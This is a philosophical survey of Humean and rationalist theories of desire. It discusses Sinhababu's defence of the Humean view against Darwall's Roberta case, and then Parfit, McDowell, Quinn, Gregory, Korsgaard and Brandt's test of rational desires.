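Sinhababu borrows an illustration from Hume. Themistocles secretly planned to make Athens supreme at sea by burning the other Greek states' ships, which were gathered in a nearby port. The Athenians had him explain the plan to Aristides alone, who reported that nothing could be more advantageous or more unjust, and they unanimously rejected it. A historian had praised their love of justice, but Hume thought it mattered more that they had heard only the abstract word "advantage". If they could have pictured the burning ships, they might have voted differently. So even on a Humean view, how someone learns a fact can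 matter as much as what the fact is.

Finally, there are two kinds of desire. Getting what we positively desire delights us, and missing it disappoints us. With an aversion, such as the wish not to miss a flight, we feel relief if things go well and anxiety or dread if they don't.

The distinction helps to explain the feeling of obligation, which Kant and others have taken as a sign that something besides desire can move us. In Sinhababu's example, a teacher has promised to return his students' papers in the morning when friends invite him to a party. The party excites him, but he dreads facing the students without their papers. He might say that he is staying in because he has to, not because he wants to. But an aversion to breaking his promise would produce just these feelings, and people often use "want" only for positive desires. If he is so reliable that he never seriously considers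 the party, he may hardly feel the aversion, just as someone offered $100 to jump from a fourth-floor window would refuse without bothering to imagine the fall.

In the dissertation, Sinhababu holds that a desire necessarily motivates us and causes pleasure and displeasure. He regards the effects on attention, the influence of vivid images and the two flavours as contingent. He also regards it as contingent that reasoning cannot change desires without starting from an existing desire.

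### Roberta and the textile workers

Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983) contains a well-known case that seems to break the second principle. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town. She gets a pleasant picture of the world and her place in it from newspapers, school, television, family, and friends. She knows vaguely that there is poverty and suffering somewhere but sees no connection with her own life.

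At university, Roberta watches a film about textile workers in the southern United States. Many of them have brown lung, a disease caused by cotton dust. Their wages are low, and their employers have long used violence and other illegal methods to stop them from forming a union. She is shocked and dismayed. In the discussion afterwards, someone suggests helping with a boycott of one company that has been especially flagrant in trying to destroy the union, and she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets at local shops.

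Darwall accepts that Roberta may well have a desire to help once she has seen the film. He claims that this desire results from her awareness of the workers' unjustifiable suffering, which she takes as a reason to act, and that we do not need an earlier desire to explain why it moved her. He considers the alternative that she already had a general desire to relieve suffering, saw an opportunity to satisfy it, and drew the practical conclusion, but he replies, "This need not be what happened".

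Darwall also argues that what we know about Roberta doesn't fit the view that she already wanted to relieve other people's suffering. People who want something tend to think about it and look into whether they could bring it about, and she had done neither. He thinks imagination and sensitivity are part of what makes a person capable of being moved. If so, Roberta's existing desires don't determine which facts can move her.

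In *Desires, Reasons, and Causes* (2003), Darwall later gave up a related claim, that our wanting something never adds to our reasons. He came to think that if a middle-aged woman doesn't want to eat her broccoli, that is a reason for her parents to stop pressing it on her. He still held that desires are generally based on reasons, and that these reasons don't depend on what we already want.

Sinhababu replies that Darwall has considered the wrong desire. People who care about suffering mostly just want others not to suffer, so they are satisfied if someone else helps and upset to learn that there is more suffering than they thought. If Roberta had instead wanted to relieve suffering herself, she might have welcomed the opportunity, as a person who wants to eat pizza is glad to see one.

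Roberta's shock and dismay are therefore evidence that she wanted others not to suffer before she saw the film. Someone with this desire should feel displeasure when a film vividly presents others' suffering, and also when she learns how much of it there is. Roberta's sheltered life would make the second reaction stronger, because it had probably given her an unrealistic idea of how happy other people were.

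It would also explain why she had never looked into the matter. Sinhababu strongly desires that his mother not come to harm, but on most days he does not think about it, because she is healthy and lives in a safe place. If he learned that she was in danger, or even woke from a bad dream about her, the desire would drive his thoughts. Roberta's aversion to suffering could have been dormant for the same reason.

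He doubts that imagination could have moved her without such a desire. Suppose a student called Pinkerton dislikes working-class people and enjoys seeing them humiliated. He could watch the film, picture the workers' lives just as vividly as Roberta does, and then look for a summer job as an anti-union thug.

If all this is right, the film activated a standing desire, and the discussion afterwards gave Roberta a derived desire to hand out leaflets. Humeans can accept both changes, and neither involves revising an intrinsic desire.

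Nomy Arpaly finds the reply convincing in her review of Sinhababu's later book, *Humean Nature*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She compares Roberta to Carrie, a carefree person who reads a powerful account of the dangers of not saving for retirement. Carrie suddenly becomes anxious and, to her friends' surprise, starts to invest. She probably already cared about her future finances, because otherwise the facts would not have made her anxious.

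The comparison works well because nearly everyone wants to avoid being poor in old age, so we would assume Carrie had that desire before she read anything. We can say something similar about Roberta, since almost everyone who reaches university has at some point minded when someone was hurt. Sinhababu's explanation is very plausible as a guess about a typical student. But his principle applies to every human being, so it would be refuted by one person who reasoned her way to such a desire without starting from an existing one.

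### The appeal to simplicity

Roberta's shock may have come from a belief instead. Perhaps the film convinced her that the workers were being wronged, and this belief both upset her and moved her to act. Sinhababu admits that if we considered only her case, this explanation might seem as good as his own. To infer an earlier desire from her shock, we need some reason to think that a belief alone would not have caused it, in addition to knowing that desires cause displeasure.

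Sinhababu favours the Humean explanation because it belongs to a simpler theory of the mind. Humeans and rationalists agree that desires move people who are hungry, thirsty or lustful, since reasoning can neither create those states nor get rid of them. Both also need aversions to explain why a person surrounded by bees feels anxious and moves away. Rationalists add another process, in which a belief creates a desire without help from an older one, but they cannot point to any equally uncontroversial example of it. If we can explain Roberta's behaviour and feelings without this process, he argues, we should not believe in it.

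Hunger and lust are rather special, however. *Neil Sinhababu: Humean Nature* (2017), a set of critical notes for a discussion in Budapest, objects that reasoning might be able to change other desires even if it cannot change our appetites. The notes also argue that a theory that posits few kinds of thing can become implausible if its explanations are too convoluted, and they give the treatment of Roberta as one example. Sinhababu anticipates this complaint in his book. He says we should look for the simplest psychology overall, because the simplest explanation of each phenomenon on its own would always be a new force invented for it.

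Olof Leffler's *How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?* (2022) argues that the Humean theory is not clearly simpler even than its close competitors. On some of these, beliefs cause actions by themselves, and on others the cause is a "besire", a single state that both represents the world and motivates. This objection applies most directly to the first principle, because Leffler is comparing theories of action. But the paper also distinguishes positing few kinds of thing from positing few things of each kind. In Roberta's case, the Humean avoids positing an extra kind of process by positing an additional desire, and must do the same for everyone else who seems to have been moved by the facts alone.

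May has argued that rationalist explanations can be just as simple as Humean ones. In *Humean replies to Regard for Reason* (2019), Sinhababu answers that we should count mental processes by the states they connect. A step from beliefs alone to a desire is then a different kind of process from a step that starts with a desire, even if we call both reasoning. This way of counting seems reasonable to me, but simplicity can only decide between explanations that fit the evidence equally well, and we still need to know whether the Humean explanation fits it as well as the rationalist one.

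### Can we always find an earlier desire?

May makes the example harder for the Humean. In his version, the film leads Roberta to believe she has a moral obligation to help, and she helps because of this belief. An aversion to suffering no longer seems enough, since it would give the belief no role in explaining why she helps. The most natural alternative is a desire to do whatever is right. But people often explain what they do without mentioning such a desire. When Charlie Crist, a former governor of Florida, proposed a pardon for the singer Jim Morrison, he said, "I just think it's the right thing to do". May thinks Humeans need to give an argument for adding a desire to explanations like this one.

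Not mentioning a desire is weak evidence of not having one. If I say I took an umbrella because it was raining, I haven't denied that I wanted to stay dry. Sinhababu accepts that a desire not to do wrong sometimes combines with a moral belief to motivate us, but he thinks moral motivation more often comes directly from the desires contained in emotions such as guilt.

More recently, May has argued that Roberta's case cannot settle the dispute. In a letter published as *Joshua May's Reply* (2018), he points out that Darwall invented her, so whether she had an earlier desire is "kind of up to him". If Darwall stipulates that she had none, Humeans will say the story is impossible, and their opponents will disagree.

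With a real person, we could look for the desire's other effects. If Roberta had always been averse to suffering, she should have winced when a schoolmate broke an arm, felt relieved when a lost child turned up, and been quick to notice a stranger crying. An old friend could tell us whether she did. Suppose she had often seen people in distress without showing any of these signs, and began to care only after learning about the mills. Sinhababu could still say that her aversion had been very weak, or that nothing had activated it before. But without independent evidence for either claim, he would be positing the desire only because his theory requires it.

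So the theory can be tested, and Sinhababu says that we should reject it if people do not have the experiences it predicts. But these experiences are not perfectly reliable signs of desire. Arpaly notes that people can take great pleasure in daydreams that no bribe would persuade them to act out. If pleasure can occur without motivation, perhaps distress can too, and someone might be upset by a film without having a desire that would move them to do anything about it.

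It is also possible that the film itself made Roberta sympathetic. Suppose the first few minutes showed workers struggling to breathe, and this gave her a new aversion to suffering. She would then find the rest of the film distressing, just as she would if she had arrived with the aversion. Her dismay would be evidence that she had a desire, but not that she had it before the film.

Such a change need not refute Sinhababu either. If the images gave her the desire through something like the association that makes a baby want its mother nearby, she acquired it without reasoning. A Humean can answer an apparent counterexample either by finding an earlier desire or by denying that the person reasoned. Whether that denial is correct depends on what counts as reasoning.

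### How a desire and a belief combine

Alex King (2018), in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, asks what it means for a desire and a belief to "combine" in reasoning. They might fit together and stay as they were, produce a third state and continue to exist alongside it, or be used up in producing a third state. King takes Sinhababu to mean the second.

Sinhababu answers that combining phrases is a better comparison. "See you" is still a phrase when we add "in the future" to make a longer one. In the same way, a desire for a means is made up of the desire for the end and the belief that connects them. If Roberta's desire to hand out leaflets consists of her aversion to suffering and her belief that the boycott will help, the desire should disappear when she learns that the boycott is useless, because she has lost the belief that was part of it. This also makes sense of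 Hume's remark that passions yield "without any opposition" when we discover that a means will not work.

King also asks why these states combine at all. Sinhababu answers that desire directs attention. Wanting water makes a thirsty person notice taps and glasses, which brings to mind the belief that filling a glass would provide some. King compares this to saying that magnets snap together whenever they get close enough, which may be true but doesn't explain why magnets do this and eggs don't. Sinhababu accepts that his explanation stops here. He thinks the way desires and beliefs combine is a basic law of psychology, just as carbon's forming four bonds is basic to organic chemistry, and that explaining it would take a more fundamental science.

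That is a fair answer, since every theory has to stop explaining somewhere, but King's questions about what counts as reasoning are harder to answer. If seeing a bus makes someone want a cookie, they haven't reasoned. Sinhababu suggests that in reasoning, some mental states quickly produce others because of the structure of their contents. As King points out, this seems to include wishful thinking, in which wanting something to be true quickly produces the belief that it will be. We could exclude such cases by using rules about which conclusions people ought to draw, but Sinhababu's theory is supposed to describe how minds work without such rules. Sinhababu concedes that he should probably just call wishful thinking bad reasoning.

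He adds that his case against Smith doesn't depend on a definition. He agrees with his opponents that if beliefs alone could create new desires, this would count as reasoning, and he denies only that human beings can do it. But this makes it harder for him to dismiss the possibility that Roberta's sympathy was new. His principle still holds if the images made her care, but if her new beliefs about the mills did so without any earlier desire, then by his own standard she reasoned her way to a desire and the principle is false.

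A film is a poor test, because it presents the facts and the images together. A better test would be whether someone who had never seemed to mind such things came to care about the workers for their own sake after reading the same facts in a dry report. Even if they did, we would know only that a belief had created an intrinsic desire. The rationalist would still have to show that the facts were a good reason for that desire.

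## The rationalist case that facts can give or remove the grounds of a desire

Rationalists who think a fact can be a good reason for an intrinsic desire often start from how people explain what they want. Most people, if asked why they want a stranger's headache to stop, would say that headaches hurt, which is a fact about the headache rather than about themselves. Parfit takes such answers at face value. For him, a fact gives us a reason for a desire when it counts in favour of having that desire, just as fingerprints on a gun can count in favour of a belief about who fired it. He doesn't think we can explain "counts in favour of" in other terms, because it just means "is a reason for".

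This won't satisfy a Humean who wants to know how the families' distress could count against digging on the hillside. But Humeans rely on the same unexplained relation when they say that evidence supports a belief. Parfit claims that this relation also holds between facts and desires.

Parfit calls his theory value-based and contrasts it with desire-based theories, according to which all practical reasons come from what we want, or from what would motivate us after informed deliberation. The two kinds of theory often have the same implications for what we should do, since most of what people want is worth having to some degree. Parfit thinks this helps explain why so many people accept desire-based theories. On his theory, the facts that make an aim worth achieving give us a reason to want it and the same reason to pursue it. We would have this reason even if we lacked the desire, and its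 strength depends on how good the aim is, not on how much we want it.

Wanting something can still affect a person's reasons indirectly. If a person badly wants to hear a song, hearing it may give her pleasure, and not hearing it may distract her all afternoon. Parfit counts the pleasure and the distraction as reasons to play the song, but not the desire itself.

Parfit also separates what we have reason to want, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for us to want, which depends on our beliefs. So a man who mistakes petrol for gin can rationally want to drink it, though he has no reason to. More controversially, Parfit claims that we can be right or wrong in the same way about what is worth wanting for its own sake.

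Thomas Nagel had already challenged the Humean account of where desires come from in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He accepted that a desire underlies every intentional action, but distinguished desires that simply come over us, such as hunger, from "motivated" desires, which we reach by deliberating. Suppose a man realises that his heel is on someone's gouty toe, and so wants to move his foot. For Nagel, the other person's pain can explain both the desire and the action. According to Adrian Piper's *Nagel's Internalism*, a motivated desire has motivational force only if the judgement that produced it does.

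Donald Davidson suggested that in such cases we just take a background desire for granted, such as a wish not to hurt people. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, thinks our ordinary ways of talking are too unsystematic to settle the matter. He also argues that Nagel should not have called beliefs motives. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, will conclude that the match is off. Her two beliefs explain and support this conclusion, but they are not her motive for it. We would normally say a belief had a motive only if it was wishful thinking. In the same way, a belief might rationally explain a desire without being a motive for it.

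Smith then distinguishes two forms of rationalism. A belief-rationalist thinks that certain beliefs, such as the belief that one is hurting someone, should by themselves produce a desire in a rational person. A desire-rationalist thinks that every fully rational person already has a certain background desire, perhaps for everyone's desires to be satisfied, and that beliefs only show them how to satisfy it. Sinhababu's principles leave open only the second view, on which reason can require an intrinsic desire even though learning facts changes only derived ones.

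T. M. Scanlon states a more general view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), in terms of judgement-sensitive attitudes. An ideally rational person would have such an attitude whenever they judged that there was sufficient reason for it, and would lose it if they judged that there was not. Scanlon counts belief, fear and admiration as judgement-sensitive, but not hunger. In his later book *Being Realistic About Reasons*, he argues that truths about reasons do not reduce to other kinds of truth.

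### A desire that loses its point

Suppose Anna, a cellist, hears that a rival made fun of her playing in front of the whole orchestra. She wants him to be humiliated. She doesn't expect this to help her career, and she would be glad of it even if nobody connected it with her. A month later, a friend who was in the room tells her that he never said anything of the kind.

We can try to describe her change of mind with the weighing model. Suppose her desire to see him humiliated has strength 7, and her general dislike of seeing people suffer has strength 4. When she hears the truth, she also feels ashamed and wants to make it up to him, which adds 2 to the opposing side. If the news had affected only that side, she would still want him humiliated, by 7 to 6, but she no longer wants it at all.

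If Anna's friend had instead confirmed the insult but added that the rival was ill, pity might have outweighed Anna's grudge without removing it. Once he recovered, she might start hoping for a disaster again. Similarly, the concertgoer whose desire was only outweighed would go back to the hall if her friend no longer needed help.

Only a strong desire can outweigh another strong desire, but one small fact can undercut a desire of any strength. If Anna's grudge had a strength of 70, pity with a strength of 5 would hardly affect it, but learning that there was no insult should still end it.

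Philosophers draw the same distinction for beliefs. When a wall looks red, learning that a red light is shining on it takes away our ground for thinking it is red, but isn't evidence that it is another colour. Likewise, what Anna learns removes her reason for wanting her rival to fail without giving her a reason to want him to succeed. If the friend turns out to have been lying to protect him, she has her original reason back.

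A Humean can accept all of this by calling Anna's desire derived. Perhaps she wanted whoever insulted her to suffer for it, and thought her rival had done it. We could test this by telling her that the insult was real but came from a trombonist. If she now wants the trombonist humiliated, her desire has moved to a new object, like the desire of the man who wanted gin and looked for a different bottle. If her desire disappears, the Humean has to attribute a more specific underlying desire to her, perhaps that this rival suffer for insulting her.

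The redescription is plausible for Anna, but we can then ask why she has the more general desire for people who insult others to suffer. She might say that they deserve to be humiliated. Suppose she later watches someone being publicly humiliated, sees what it does to him, and decides that nobody deserves it for a few unkind words. Her general desire then ends too. A Humean can reply that this desire was also derived, and that she really wanted people to get what they deserve.

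As with Roberta, the Humean needs independent evidence for that desire, such as her anger at injustices to strangers. Without such evidence, the claim that facts never undercut intrinsic desires is true only by definition. So Anna's first change of mind shows how a desire can lose its grounds without being outweighed by another desire, but it does not show that this can happen to an intrinsic desire.

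### Reasons that fall silent

John McDowell thinks a reason can also lose its force while the fact behind it remains true. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell 1979) starts from Aristotle's distinction between virtue and continence, or self-control. A courageous soldier can hold his position without having to overcome an inclination to run, as a merely self-controlled soldier must.

McDowell argues that the courageous soldier does not weigh the danger against the need to hold the position. If he did, he would be treating the danger as a reason to run, and McDowell asks why he should not then feel an inclination to run in proportion to the weight he gives it. That inclination would make him no different from the self-controlled soldier. We could say instead that he does not care whether he lives, but Aristotle rightly rejects this idea of courage. On McDowell's view, the need to stay silences the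 danger, so that "the risk to life and limb" is not, here and now, any reason to leave.

The danger is real, and it would be a good reason for him to leave if nothing depended on his staying. Anna's supposed insult would not have been a reason in any situation, since it never happened. McDowell thinks that when a soldier knows he should stay but runs, a desire has clouded the soldier's appreciation of what he sees.

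Some virtue ethicists find silencing an implausible picture of human virtue, and think that the absence of inner conflict is enough to distinguish virtue from self-control. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that this criticism is at most half right, because if McDowell is wrong about silencing, acting well can involve a real loss, and a virtuous person can justifiably feel bad about it. Vigani (2019) defends silencing in *Virtuous Construal*, describing it as a psychological phenomenon in which some considerations do not operate as reasons in a virtuous person's deliberation. This seems compatible with the soldier grieving over a wound afterwards, provided that the risk of being wounded played no part in his decision.

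A Humean can appeal to attention to explain why a courageous soldier ignores danger. If he badly wants to protect his friends, he will think about them rather than the danger, much as a hungry person notices the pie and not the table. But a drunk looking for a fight may ignore danger just as completely. McDowell thinks the courageous soldier is also right to ignore it, and describing where his attention goes cannot explain why he is right.

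### Turning on every radio

A fact cannot undercut or silence the case for a desire if the person sees nothing in favour of it. Warren Quinn, in "Putting Rationality in its Place" (1993), imagines a man who simply has a disposition to turn on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't do this to hear music or the news, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on.

Quinn thinks it is obvious that this disposition gives the man no reason to touch a radio. Yet if wanting something is only being disposed to bring it about, the man wants radios to be on, and a Humean who thinks that desires provide reasons must say that he has a reason to turn them on. Chang's *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?* illustrates Quinn's point with a drinks machine. The machine's state makes it release a can when someone puts in a dollar, but does not justify releasing the can. Quinn thinks the man lacks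 any view of what he does as good.

A Humean can say instead that the man with the radios lacks feeling. In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) defends the view that reason favours one end over another only for the sake of further ends. But he does not think that every disposition to act sets an end. On his account, roughly, we care about something if fully imagining it would please us or if imagining its absence would pain us. A mother delighted by the thought of her children's happiness cares about it. If the man feels nothing of this kind, he has no desire to turn the radios on and so no reason to do so. Sinhababu can say the same, since he thinks that desires necessarily cause pleasure and displeasure.

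Suppose we add that the man longs to hear the click and that a silent radio spoils his morning. Then it is much less obvious that he has no reason to turn it on. Parfit can say that the reason is the pleasure or relief the man would get. Chang thinks that feeling like doing something can itself be a reason to do it, even when the person doesn't believe they have any other. For example, she sometimes feels like turning a cartwheel when she walks down the street.

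The case for Chang's view is clearest when other reasons are tied. Tanyi (2009), in *Desires as additional reasons?*, discusses Joseph Raz's example of a hungry person choosing between a banana and a pear when the merits of the fruits don't settle the choice. If she feels more like the pear, it seems she should take it. Raz argues that our desires already rest on reasons, so counting a desire as an extra reason would count the same reasons twice. But this objection doesn't apply if her preference for the pear doesn't rest on a reason.

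Archer (2013), in *The Rational Significance of Desire*, replies that a desire may be no better than a coin toss as a rational guide. Both give us a way to choose, but perhaps neither counts in favour of the option chosen. Yet people sometimes toss a coin, are disappointed by the result, and take the other option. They seem to give their disappointment some weight that they do not give the coin, though perhaps only because it helps them predict what they will enjoy.

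Humeans could also deny that Quinn's radio man has a reason to turn on radios by saying that only a person's values provide reasons. Hubin, in *Desires, Whims and Values*, points out that this would deal with "alien" desires, which people have but do not identify with. But innocent whims would then provide no reasons either, so Chang would have no reason to turn her cartwheel. The appeal to feeling is a better reply, and it means Quinn has refuted only Humeans who think a bare disposition to act is enough to provide a reason.

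### Desires that can be mistaken

Quinn's own explanation belongs to an old tradition. Aristotle wrote that the object of desire is either the good or the apparent good, and medieval philosophers held that we desire things only "under the guise of the good". On some modern versions, to want something is for it to appear good to us, much as a stick half in water appears bent.

Scanlon's account of desire is similar. He thinks that when we want something in the ordinary sense, our attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in its favour. In his example, he keeps reading advertisements for new computers and dwelling on their features, even though he has decided he has no reason to buy one.

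Gregory defends a stronger view in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, that wanting to do something just is believing that one has a reason to do it. A belief should fit the world, whereas we try to make the world fit our desires, so it may seem impossible for one mental state to be both. Gregory replies that it can be both if what it represents as true differs from what it moves us to make true. If Anna wants to practise, she believes that she has a reason to practise, and that same belief can move her to practise.

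He argues that this would explain why desires respond to evidence. If someone offers us a spare plane ticket to China, we work out whether we want it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather. Reviews may put us off a film whose trailer looked thrilling, or make us want to see one that looks terrible. Appearances respond much less to evidence. For example, a stick in water still looks bent after someone has explained why.

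Humeans can explain these examples too. Most people go to films because they expect to enjoy them, so their desire to see one is derived, and a bad review weakens it by changing what they expect. To support Gregory's theory over the Humean one, we would need a case in which testimony changed what someone wanted for its own sake.

Sinhababu also proposes an explanation for why our desires usually agree with our beliefs about value. He thinks that emotions contain desires, that these desires cause pleasant or unpleasant feelings, and that the feelings cause beliefs about value, much as experiences of colour cause beliefs about colour. If he is right, the desire typically comes before the belief. Gregory's theory also faces a formal challenge from David Lewis's argument that theories of this kind conflict with standard decision theory.

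If Gregory or the defenders of appearances are right, Hume was wrong to think that a passion cannot conflict with the truth. A desire is mistaken if its object only seems good, or if the person falsely believes that they have a reason to pursue it. But these are different kinds of mistake. If desires are appearances, a desire for something worthless is misleading in the way a straight stick that looks bent is misleading, and the person need not be irrational unless they trust the appearance when they know better. If desires are beliefs, a person who wants something despite strong evidence that they have no reason to pursue it is irrational, whether or not they act on the desire.

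### What follows if a reason leaves us cold

Humeans have often argued that reason cannot require us to want anything because it cannot motivate us. Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, thinks they have this backwards. She argues that doubt about whether reason can motivate us ("motivational skepticism") always depends on doubt about whether reason gives us any guidance on what to do ("content skepticism"). Russell explains in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* that the classic form of content skepticism is Hume's view that reason finds the means to our ends but cannot determine the ends.

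Smith's reconstruction of her argument begins with a requirement of reason that nearly everyone accepts, which is that we want the means to our ends. Suppose a man wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is one, but has no desire to buy that painting. Even if all his beliefs are true and he reasons perfectly from one to another, he is being irrational. So reason requires something of our desires as well as our beliefs.

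People do not always meet this requirement. Korsgaard says that rage, depression, distraction, grief and illness can stop us from responding to a consideration we are aware of. If the man is too depressed to care about the painting, we conclude that he is not fully rational, not that the requirement doesn't exist.

Suppose someone proposes that reason also requires us to want to help another person whenever we know that we can give them what they desire. If reason does require this, then knowing that we can help will make us want to help, insofar as we are rational. If a man knows he can help and remains indifferent, he may be irrational, or there may be no such requirement, and we cannot infer which from his indifference. A Humean therefore needs some other argument against the requirement, and that argument would be a case for content scepticism.

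This defence is effective, but it gives no positive support to any requirement beyond taking the means to our ends. The defence would also be too easy if it let us dismiss every failure to be moved as irrational. Korsgaard replies that her condition is not trivial as long as we do not give a trivial definition of what interferes with rationality.

Smith finds a difficulty in her own discussion. Following Kant, she describes someone who can reason about what is true but not about what to do. Such a person might be calm and healthy yet unable to want the means to their ends. If they still have a reason to take those means, then someone can have a reason that cannot move them, even when nothing like rage or illness interferes.

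Experiments could still matter to the dispute. Suppose they showed that no human being, Roberta included, ever reasons from facts alone to an intrinsic desire. A belief-rationalist would then have to say that everyone falls short of what reason requires, and we might wonder why reason requires it of us. A desire-rationalist would have less to explain, because on that view rational people already have the required desires.

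### Desires that outlast their reasons

Rationalists also have to explain why people so often keep wanting things after deciding there is no reason to want them. Chang describes a diabetic who wants a piece of chocolate cake. He knows that he doesn't like chocolate cake and that a single bite would put him in a fatal coma, so he believes he has no reason to eat it. Raz thinks that our desires, apart from mere urges, last only as long as we believe we have reasons for them. If so, the diabetic should no longer want the cake.

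Scanlon can answer that his claim concerns ideally rational people. Fear, like the diabetic's desire, often persists against our judgement. A passenger who is convinced that flying is safe may still be terrified at take-off, but her fear is still open to criticism, and she will probably call it irrational herself. On this view, rational standards still apply to a desire that persists against our judgement, and its persistence shows that we are not fully rational.

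Gregory tries to show that the desire and the judgement do not really conflict. Scanlon would presumably accept a free computer if it involved no hassle, so he must see some reason to have one. His desire is weak, even though it comes to mind often. Gregory also considers a heroin addict who craves the drug but thinks she has very little reason to take it. She may have only a weak desire that moves her more than it should, or something more primitive than a desire may be driving her. Gregory suspects real addicts are moved by both, as well as by a genuine wish to avoid withdrawal.

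He is probably right about the computer. But if we classify a motive as a drive only because it does not respond to the person's judgement, we make it true by definition that desires respond to judgement. Humeans make a similar mistake if they call a desire derived only because a fact has undercut it. Gregory's account of addiction needs an independent way to tell a drive from a desire.

The reply that persistent desires are irrational works for some desires but not for hunger. Suppose a patient knows why she must not eat before an operation and is still hungry. Her hunger is not irrational, because the rumbling in her stomach was never a response to a reason. Gregory sensibly distinguishes this feeling from the desire to eat, which can depend on whether we take the feeling as a reason to eat. The patient may want to eat because it would end an unpleasant sensation, but want on balance to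 wait because the operation outweighs that ground for eating.

A drug might make a man ravenous just after a large meal. He may know that he doesn't need food, but his hunger is no more irrational than seeing a straight stick in water as bent. Rationalists should therefore say that their theory does not apply to the feeling of hunger. This seems correct, but it limits the theory, since many people would give hunger as their first example of a desire.

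The reply also fails for grief, but for a different reason. Suppose a widow wants to talk to her husband again. Learning that he had died showed her that she could not satisfy this desire, but it did not show that talking to him was not worth wanting. The things that made his company good are still reasons to wish for it, so she still has grounds for her longing and we need not call it irrational. Her longing also fits badly with Gregory's theory, which analyses desires to act and assumes that we can treat other desires as desires to bring something about. She may long to talk to her husband without believing that she has a reason to do anything.

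Other desires that come with grief can lose their grounds. A widow might want her husband's doctor to lose his job because she thinks he missed something. If she then learns that nobody could have saved her husband, she is in the same position as Anna. We might not blame her for still wanting the doctor to lose his job a week later, but it would make sense to tell her that he had done nothing wrong.

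The charge of irrationality is most convincing for ambition. Suppose a lawyer has spent ten years trying to become a partner because she thought partners got the interesting cases. She discovers that they spend most of their time looking for clients, and that she would hate doing this. The extra money does not matter to her. She decides there is nothing in the job for her, but she still works weekends and feels sick when a colleague gets promoted. If her desire rested on the supposed merits of the job, it has lost its ground and she should give it up, as her friends might tell her and she might agree.

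A Humean will say that she simply has two conflicting desires, one to become a partner and one to be free of that ambition. But the conflict alone does not show which desire is at fault, and she thinks the ambition is. The Humean has a better reply if she also enjoys daydreaming about being introduced as a partner and was competitive about school prizes long before she had heard of law firms. She may then want status for its own sake, and what she has learned about the job gives her no reason to stop wanting it. To call her ambition irrational, the rationalist would have to argue that status is not worth wanting for its own sake.

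## Brandt's test: which desires survive repeated exposure to the facts

The American moral philosopher Richard Brandt thought we could criticise a desire like the lawyer's without first deciding whether status is worth wanting. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposes that a desire, whatever it is for, is rational if it would survive when the person faced the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly, and irrational if it would not.

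Brandt calls this procedure "cognitive psychotherapy". Sennett points out in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the name is misleading, because Brandt does not mean any of the real therapies with similar names. He takes from clinical practice only the parts that confront a patient with facts and logic.

### What goes into the test

Brandt applies the test to intrinsic desires and aversions. A desire is intrinsic if it would persist when the person set aside the likely consequences of getting what they want. The lawyer's desire to be a partner is intrinsic if she would still have it while ignoring the salary and the kind of work partners do.

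The person then has to repeatedly bring to mind the relevant available information, "in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time". According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), information is available if the science and methods of the person's own time could in principle provide it. It is ideally vivid if the person takes it in while alert, in plenty of detail and without doubting it.

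Brandt's test counts only available information. In 1900 nobody had shown that cigarettes cause lung cancer, so a smoker's desire for cigarettes could pass the test then and fail it now, even though smoking was just as dangerous then. This raises the question of why the test should not count all true facts.

Brandt also forbids anyone to use their prestige to influence the person, offer rewards, threaten punishments or describe the desire in evaluative language. He even rules out relaxation exercises. If a man stopped wanting to gamble because his mother called it beneath him, we would not know whether the facts about gambling had any effect on him. Brandt wants what he calls "value-free reflection", in which only facts and logic can make a difference.

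For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it, whether or not the person ever goes through it.

### How facts could weaken a desire

Brandt uses the psychology of learning to explain why a desire would give way to information. Adrian Piper describes the theory in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of her book *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*. On this theory, we are born finding some things pleasant and others unpleasant. If something neutral regularly accompanies one of these, we come to find it pleasant or unpleasant too. Pairing the thought of a pleasant thing with something unpleasant can put us off the pleasant thing. When we learn to like one thing, we also like similar things, and we like them more the more similar they are.

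Desires can weaken in the same ways, and Piper describes three. In counterconditioning, something unpleasant replaces the pleasant thing that used to accompany the object. In inhibition, nothing replaces it, and the object gradually stops attracting us on its own. In discrimination, we remind ourselves how the object differs from things we have been grouping with it. Piper considers discrimination the most important for Brandt's argument, and it looks the most like thinking. For example, a woman bitten by a dog in childhood might go over the differences between that dog and her neighbour's elderly spaniel until she no longer minds the spaniel.

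Her fear belongs to one of Brandt's four kinds of mistaken desire or aversion, those acquired by generalising from untypical cases. Another kind depends on false beliefs. Piper's example is someone who wants to be a stockbroker because they think their parents want them to be financially secure for life, when the parents actually care more about their child's happiness. A third kind comes from advertising or the surrounding culture instead of experience, such as a dislike of a low-prestige job that is actually quite satisfying. The last kind comes from severe deprivation early in life. For example, childhood poverty may leave someone with a drive to pile up money, and childhood neglect with a drive to be noticed.

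Suppose this last explanation is true of the lawyer. Her parents were usually too busy to give her much attention, but they came to every prize-giving, and she learned to want prizes. By the time she joined the firm, she wanted any distinction that people would applaud, and partnership was the nearest one.

To test her desire, we first collect the relevant facts. Her colleagues will congratulate her for about a week. Most of them do not think much about who is a partner, and those who like her will like her just as much if she never becomes one. Applause once meant that her parents were in the room, but now it comes mostly from people she hardly knows. We leave out her friends' opinion that ambition is shallow, since that is a value judgement.

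She then has to picture these things in detail and with full belief when the desire is active, such as when she is deciding whether to work on Saturday. One session will probably do nothing. But if she does this for months, she may gradually stop associating being a partner with being loved, and the idea of being a partner may become less attractive.

A desire can be partly irrational, because Brandt counts it as irrational only to the extent that the process would diminish it. If her desire has a strength of 8 and would level off at 5, we could say that the 3 points it would lose are irrational and the rest are not. If it would stay at 8, her ambition is rational, even though it began when she was a lonely child looking for her parents in the audience.

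It might well stay at 8. Piper doubts that people who grew up poor would stop wanting wealth by reflecting on their early poverty. They might congratulate themselves on how far they have come and want wealth more.

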